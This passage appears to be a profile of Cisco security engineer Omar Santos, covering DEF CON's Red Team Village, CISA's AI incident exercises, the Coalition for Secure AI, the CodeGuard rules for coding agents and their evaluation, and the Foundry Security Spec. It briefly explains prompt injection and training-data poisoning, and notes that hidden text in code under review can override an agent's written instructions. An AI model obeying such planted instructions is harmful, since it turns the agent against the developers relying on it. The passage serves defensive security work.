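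The number of Santos's academic papers is harder to check. His Cisco Press biography gives a total of more than 40, his Duke biography over 45, and his Sessionize profile, which speakers supply themselves, over 50. None of the three lists the papers.

### What the Red Team Village does

Much of this teaching costs money, but Santos also helped build a volunteer-run place to learn the same skills. DEF CON is a hacker conference that began in 1993 and now takes place each August in Las Vegas. In *My First DEF CON*, Ocab (2019) put that year's attendance at about 30,000 and the entry fee at $300 in cash. Besides the main talks, he found more than 30 "villages" on subjects such as lock picking, cars and voting machines. Thurner describes a village as a small conference inside the conference, devoted to one topic.

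The Red Team Village teaches people to attack systems with permission. It is separate from DEF CON's AI Village, which Sven Cattell founded in 2018, according to AI Village's *Leadership Team*. The two are easy to confuse because the AI Village organised a "Generative Red Team" event at DEF CON in 2023. Ocab listed both villages in 2019.

The Red Team Village existed by May 2019, when DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, announced its programme under his online name in *Red Team Village at DEF CON 27* (Dark Tangent, 2019). Beginners could get help building their own set of tools, and experienced attendees could hear talks by professionals. The village also planned four capture-the-flag contests, in which players score points by breaking into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text, or "flags". An instructor would guide beginners through the easiest contest. In another, called Sabotage, players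 would have to attack an opponent's simulated network before the opponent destroyed theirs.

The contest became much more elaborate in 2020, when the pandemic moved DEF CON online. Keramas, whose team came second, described three 24-hour rounds in *Red Team Village CTF @ Defcon 28 (Defcon Safemode)* (2020). Teams first worked through nearly 100 challenges, and the best 20 went on to research and then attack Initech, the fictional company from the film *Office Space*.

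The organisers had given Initech a website, a working phone number and employees with online accounts. One employee had left login details for the company's cloud storage in a public code repository, and the storage held a file for connecting to the internal network. Once inside, the teams collected passwords and used them to move from one group of computers to the next. On one server Keramas and the team found a report on an earlier break-in, with a link to the malware. Initech had never acted on the report, so the team was able to get into an executive's computer through the malware still running on it.

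The village has since added shorter and cheaper ways to take part. In 2025 it ran online workshops between conferences, according to its *DEF CON 33 Call for Everything!* (2025). At DEF CON that August it introduced "tactics", 10-to-15-minute lessons on a single technique. Sometimes 20 or 30 people crowded around one table to watch. Red Team Village also has a section for children and has run a village at a conference in Brazil.

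### Santos's part in the village

Santos was one of several founders of the Red Team Village, and probably not the main one. Older Cisco Press biographies credit Joseph Mlodzianowski, another Cisco security specialist, with founding the village "with the help of great friends" and describe Santos as a co-leader. Later biographies call Santos a co-founder, and his GitHub profile calls him "one of the original founders and leads". Thurner, who helped lead the village, counts him among the founders. These accounts are consistent if Santos was one of the friends who helped Mlodzianowski.

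He was one of the village's public representatives by 2021, when he and Lazzara previewed its programme in ITSPmagazine's *Signals From The Villages*. The village also connected him with co-authors Lazzara and Thurner, both co-leads, and Taylor, who helped to organise it.

Santos had given up the lead by February 2026, when Garrison introduced Mike Lisi as the village's chief executive. Lisi said he had volunteered there for several years before his election. The biography for *Redefining Hacking* still described Santos as one of the leaders in early 2025, which suggests he stepped back within the following year, but publishers often reuse old biographies, so he may have done so sooner. His website still calls him "the lead". The village planned to return to DEF CON in August 2026 with workshops and a panel on AI's place in red teaming, according to Bishop Fox's *Red Team Village at DEF CON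 34* (2026).

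## The move into AI security

AI was already part of Santos's job before *Beyond the Algorithm* came out in January 2024. In an October 2023 interview with OASIS Open, he said he led AI security research at Cisco as well as incident response and vulnerability disclosure. He introduced himself as a Distinguished Engineer, so he was probably promoted between July and October of that year. He also mentioned his "ongoing learning journey" in AI, which suggests that he was adding a subject to his existing work and did not yet see himself as a specialist in it.

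His opinions on AI were still general. He expected it to change healthcare, finance and security, and saw "a lot of risks". He thought regulation was necessary, but that companies also had to take responsibility for what they built.

### A rehearsal for AI incidents

On 13 June 2024, Santos took part in an exercise that was close to his PSIRT work. CISA brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without touching real systems. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Participants included people from Cisco, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

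The group had to respond to a simulated incident in a system that used AI and decide what information to share with whom. Neither CISA nor Santos described the incident in detail. Participants told Axios that an attack on such a system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). One likely reason is that PSIRT can usually trace a router flaw to particular lines of code and issue a corrected version, whereas a model whose training data has been corrupted by an attacker may have no faulty line to correct. The data may also have come from another company.

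Santos described the exercise in Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*. Most of his lessons were about cooperation, such as sharing information quickly and building trust between companies and government. His most specific warning was that attackers were increasingly targeting open-source models and libraries, which many AI products reuse.

CISA held a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, and then published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and what CISA may do with the reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the playbook is useful only if companies choose to report. Santos credited his colleagues Alie Fordyce, Hyrum Anderson and Josh Jackson with contributing to it, but it is hard to judge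 how much he contributed himself.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024, five weeks after the first exercise, with Santos as co-chair of its governing board. Google had spent the year before the launch pulling the group together, according to Adkins and Venables (2024) in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. OASIS Open (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as the founding "premier" sponsors. Cisco was in the second tier, with Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Santos already chaired the CSAF committee at OASIS and sat on the OASIS board, which may explain why a second-tier sponsor supplied a co-chair.

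CoSAI's charter (2024) limits the project to security risks specific to AI systems, such as an attacker tricking a company's AI assistant into leaking customer files. These risks include model theft, the data poisoning and membership inference attacks that Santos had covered in his book, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. The charter excludes misinformation, bias, hallucinations and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages.

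The governing board chooses the coalition's workstreams and sets their aims. A technical steering committee plans and supervises the work. J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic lead the committee, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced their election. Contributors write the guidance in public GitHub repositories. Under rules CoSAI (2024) adopted that August, they must first agree that a document is finished. The committee and the board then have five days to review it, the committee votes, and the board gives final approval. A co-chair of the board therefore helps set priorities and approve results but can't issue guidance alone. Santos also speaks publicly for the coalition, as he did in February 2026 when OASIS Open announced that Meta had become a premier sponsor.

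David LaBianca of Google was the other co-chair from the start. CoSAI still listed both men on its GitHub page in July 2026, but by 23 November it listed only Santos as co-chair on its leadership page, with Amanda Walker in Google's seat. LaBianca seems to have left the board.

The first workstream covers who trained an AI model and whether anyone has altered it since. The second helps defenders decide where to invest as attackers start to use AI, and the third writes checklists and scorecards for managing AI risks. CoSAI later added a fourth on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. In its review of the second year, CoSAI (2026) listed papers on responding to AI incidents, proving that nobody has tampered with a model, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

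CoSAI's founders complained in 2024 that developers faced a "patchwork" of inconsistent guidelines. The problem remained in May 2026, when several organisations formed another coalition, MOSAIC, to make AI security guidance consistent (Center for Internet Security, *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation*, 2026). CoSAI is a charter member, along with the US standards institute NIST. CoSAI has also tried to avoid duplication by bringing three other groups onto its technical committee: the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. But a small company still has to work out which group's advice to follow.

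In 2026, Cisco also joined a separate industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Chuck Sobey, who chairs a conference on chips, told Security Magazine that this alliance should pay more attention to the hardware AI runs on. His objection also applies to CoSAI's charter, since none of its examples of risk involves hardware. But the charter describes the scope as "broad by design", and Intel and Nvidia are members of the coalition, so CoSAI could take up the subject.

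Another weakness is that companies selling AI have most of the say in CoSAI's views on how to secure AI. Premier and founding sponsors can each appoint a representative to the technical committee, while everyone else shares at most one seat per workstream. CoSAI does let anyone contribute for free, and no organisation can have two votes on the committee. The governing board also includes people from at least five universities and research institutes. Outsiders can see a draft and object to it, but the sponsors can outvote them on the committee.

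### Project CodeGuard

CoSAI mostly publishes guidance for people, but Project CodeGuard gives security instructions to AI coding agents. These agents write software quickly and often repeat old mistakes, such as leaving a password in the code or failing to check what a user types. Cisco built CodeGuard for its own developers and released it as open source in October 2025. Cisco donated the project to CoSAI on 9 February 2026, as reported in OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026).

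CodeGuard consists largely of text files, or "rules", with instructions for an agent on how to write and review code safely. According to CoSAI's *software-security* (2026), the agent must check three of these rules every time it writes or reviews code. They require it never to write passwords or keys into the code, to use only modern encryption, and to handle digital certificates securely.

CodeGuard packages more specialised advice as "skills", which an agent loads when it needs them, because loading every other rule as well would give the model a lot of irrelevant text. If a developer asks for a login page, for example, the agent can fetch the guidance on authentication. Santos (2026) gave certificate validation as another example of advice to load on demand, although the skill file includes certificates in the three constant rules.

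Coding agents expect their instructions in different formats. CodeGuard's translators convert a single version of each rule for Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and others, so the project's maintainers only have to correct a mistake once. Santos wrote some of this software himself. CoSAI's *Releases* credits him with adding support for OpenCode, another coding agent, in version 1.3.1.

There is little evidence yet that other companies have taken up the work. When Cisco donated CodeGuard, it said that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would help develop it. Version 1.3.1, the first release after the move to CoSAI, listed six changes by three people, including Santos and his Cisco colleague Thomas Bartlett. It was an early release, and Cisco had promised to keep its own engineers on the project. A public directory of skills listed 238 installations of CodeGuard, but that count excludes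 anyone who copied the files directly.

### Cisco's test of the rules

Cisco has tested whether the CodeGuard rules make code safer. Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* describes an experiment with 2,717 programming requests in nine languages. His team gave every request to two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One had no outside tools, while the other could retrieve 22 CodeGuard rules through MCP and was told to check for relevant "coding guidelines" before writing. The team left the word "security" out of those instructions to avoid prompting the agent to be more careful.

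They then ran the code from both agents through static analysis tools, which look for dangerous patterns without running the program. The requests came from three collections: one Cisco wrote to match its own rules, SecurityEval from a university laboratory, and CyberSecEval from Meta.

| Collection | Requests | Warnings without rules | Warnings with rules | Reduction | Samples with no warnings |
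|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39% | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59% | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 29% | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| All three | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | 36% | not given |

The reduction was statistically significant in each collection. It's encouraging that the rules also helped on the two collections that Cisco didn't write. But the effect was smallest in CyberSecEval, by far the largest collection, which Bartlett considered closer to real projects. Over 91 per cent of its samples already had no warnings, and the rules raised that share by about two percentage points.

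Bartlett acknowledged that static analysis tools miss some flaws and report others that aren't there, and that no security expert reviewed each sample. Bartlett also acknowledged that most samples were single files and that the team used only one model. Another problem with the design is that only one agent had instructions to consult guidelines before writing, so some of the improvement may have come from that extra step. A third agent with ordinary coding guidelines would have helped to separate the effect of that step from the effect of the security rules. The team also supplied the rules as optional tools, so the test provides little evidence of how well the always-active rules work.

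Bartlett didn't report whether the safer code still worked, and in one of his examples it might not have. The task was to write code to unpack data sent by a user. The agent without the rules used Python's `pickle` format, which can let an attacker run commands on the server. The agent with the rules switched to JSON, which is much safer, but its program would fail if the incoming data were in `pickle` format. The test is reasonable evidence that CodeGuard reduces common mistakes in short pieces of code. Before anyone could rely on the 36 per cent figure, an outside group would need to repeat the test on whole applications and check that they still work.

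### The Foundry Security Spec

The Foundry Security Spec, which Cisco released in May 2026, describes a system of agents for finding flaws in existing software. Santos introduced it in Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*. He wrote that security teams often ask a model to find bugs in code and get a long list that mixes real flaws with invented ones, and that they can't tell what the model missed. Foundry's agents should produce a shorter list with evidence for each finding.

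Cisco published the specification but not its own program, which depends on the company's internal systems and would be of little use elsewhere. The specification has eight core agent roles. A Detector looks for flaws, a Triager sorts the findings, a Validator checks them and a Reporter passes on the results. The other four are the Orchestrator, the Cartographer, the Indexer and the Coverage-Guide. Five more roles are optional extensions. The specification also has about 130 requirements, each with a reason, which a coding agent can use to build a version for the user's own systems.

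A second document, the "constitution", contains eleven principles that users are not supposed to weaken. Each comes from a failure that Cisco had in practice, which the document describes so that an engineer who wants to take a shortcut can see what might go wrong. Under Foundry, an evaluation is finished when the system has covered a minimum amount of the code, set by the user, and further searching no longer finds enough to justify its cost.

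### From one flaw to a new rule

Foundry and CodeGuard are meant to work together. Bartlett's article has a simple example of the kind of flaw they look for, a database injection:

`query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{username}'"`

The program puts a visitor's input directly into a database command. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command's condition becomes true for every user, and the database can return someone else's record.

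CodeGuard already has guidance on injection, so Foundry's Detector should catch this version when it checks each function against the rules. But a company's programmers might use their own helper, `find_rows`, which accepts part of a command as text and passes it to the database. The function that handles the visitor's name would then contain no obvious database command, so the rule would miss the injection flaw.

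Foundry also has agents that explore the code without following fixed rules. One of them traces the name from the web form through `find_rows` to the database and reports a possible flaw. The Triager decides that it is worth pursuing. The Validator then tries the attack on an isolated copy of the application and gets another user's record, which confirms the flaw. The Reporter passes on the evidence, and an engineer approves a repair that sends the name to the database separately from the command:

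`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", (username,))`

The database now treats anything the visitor types as a name, even if it looks like a command.

Foundry records a "rule gap" because the rules missed a confirmed flaw. A person or an agent then writes a more general CodeGuard rule that treats any helper that passes text to the database as a database command and requires user input to be kept separate. The next scan can find the same mistake in other programs, and developers' coding agents can load the rule to avoid writing the flaw. The difficult step is deciding how general to make the rule. If it only mentions `find_rows`, it won't help any other company, but if it covers every helper that handles text, it will cause false alarms everywhere.

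### His views on AI security

Santos's most consistent view is that companies have to secure AI together. "AI security is a collective challenge that demands collective solutions," he wrote when Cisco donated CodeGuard. In 2023 he had argued similarly for open standards, telling OASIS Open that projects brought there could draw on a worldwide community's expertise. Cisco also benefits from sharing, since it gets outside help with tools it needs anyway, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A rule that one company learns from a serious mistake can protect the others with very little effort on their part.

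He also thinks that the system around a model matters more than having the latest model. Foundry is his main example, and the argument is plausible because even with a very good model, no one can show that all the code has been covered unless something keeps track. But Cisco published no comparison of the same model with and without Foundry, or of an older model inside Foundry with a newer one on its own, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the system.

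Santos wants the limits on an agent to be built into the system, not just written in the prompt. Foundry's safeguards are designed for a model that will at some point "try to do the wrong thing". If an agent must not change a live database, the safest approach is to give it no password for that database. A written instruction is weaker because the model may not follow it, or an attacker may override it with text hidden in the code under review. CodeGuard's rules are written instructions, so by Santos's standard they can make secure code more likely but can't guarantee it. Developers still need to review and test what the agent writes.

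Santos thinks people should make the final security decisions, and he leaves it to Foundry's users to make sure they do. This is partly a disclaimer, since he also makes users responsible for the results in the same passage. The principle may also become harder to follow. Santos very probably wrote the post on faster patching in the same month, and it recommended that companies install urgent fixes automatically. The two positions are compatible if people decide in advance which fixes qualify and when to reverse one, but then nobody approves each fix individually.

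Santos claims that Foundry won't become obsolete as models improve, because any evaluation will still need an orchestrator, a detector and a validator. He is probably right about the validator. A more capable model can still be wrong, and a company needs evidence before it changes important software. PSIRT has a second manager check each severity score for a similar reason. The rest of the design may not last as well. A future model might index, map and search a program in one pass, which would make some of the eight roles unnecessary. The eleven principles come from failures of the systems Cisco has used so far, and later systems may fail in other ways. Foundry also lets users build the roles however they like, which makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. Cisco could test it by running Foundry with several generations of models on code with known flaws, then removing one role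 at a time to see which roles still help.

Santos does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or about humans losing control of advanced AI. His remark about a model doing the wrong thing was advice on building a security tool. Neither that remark nor his apparent silence shows what he thinks about these questions.
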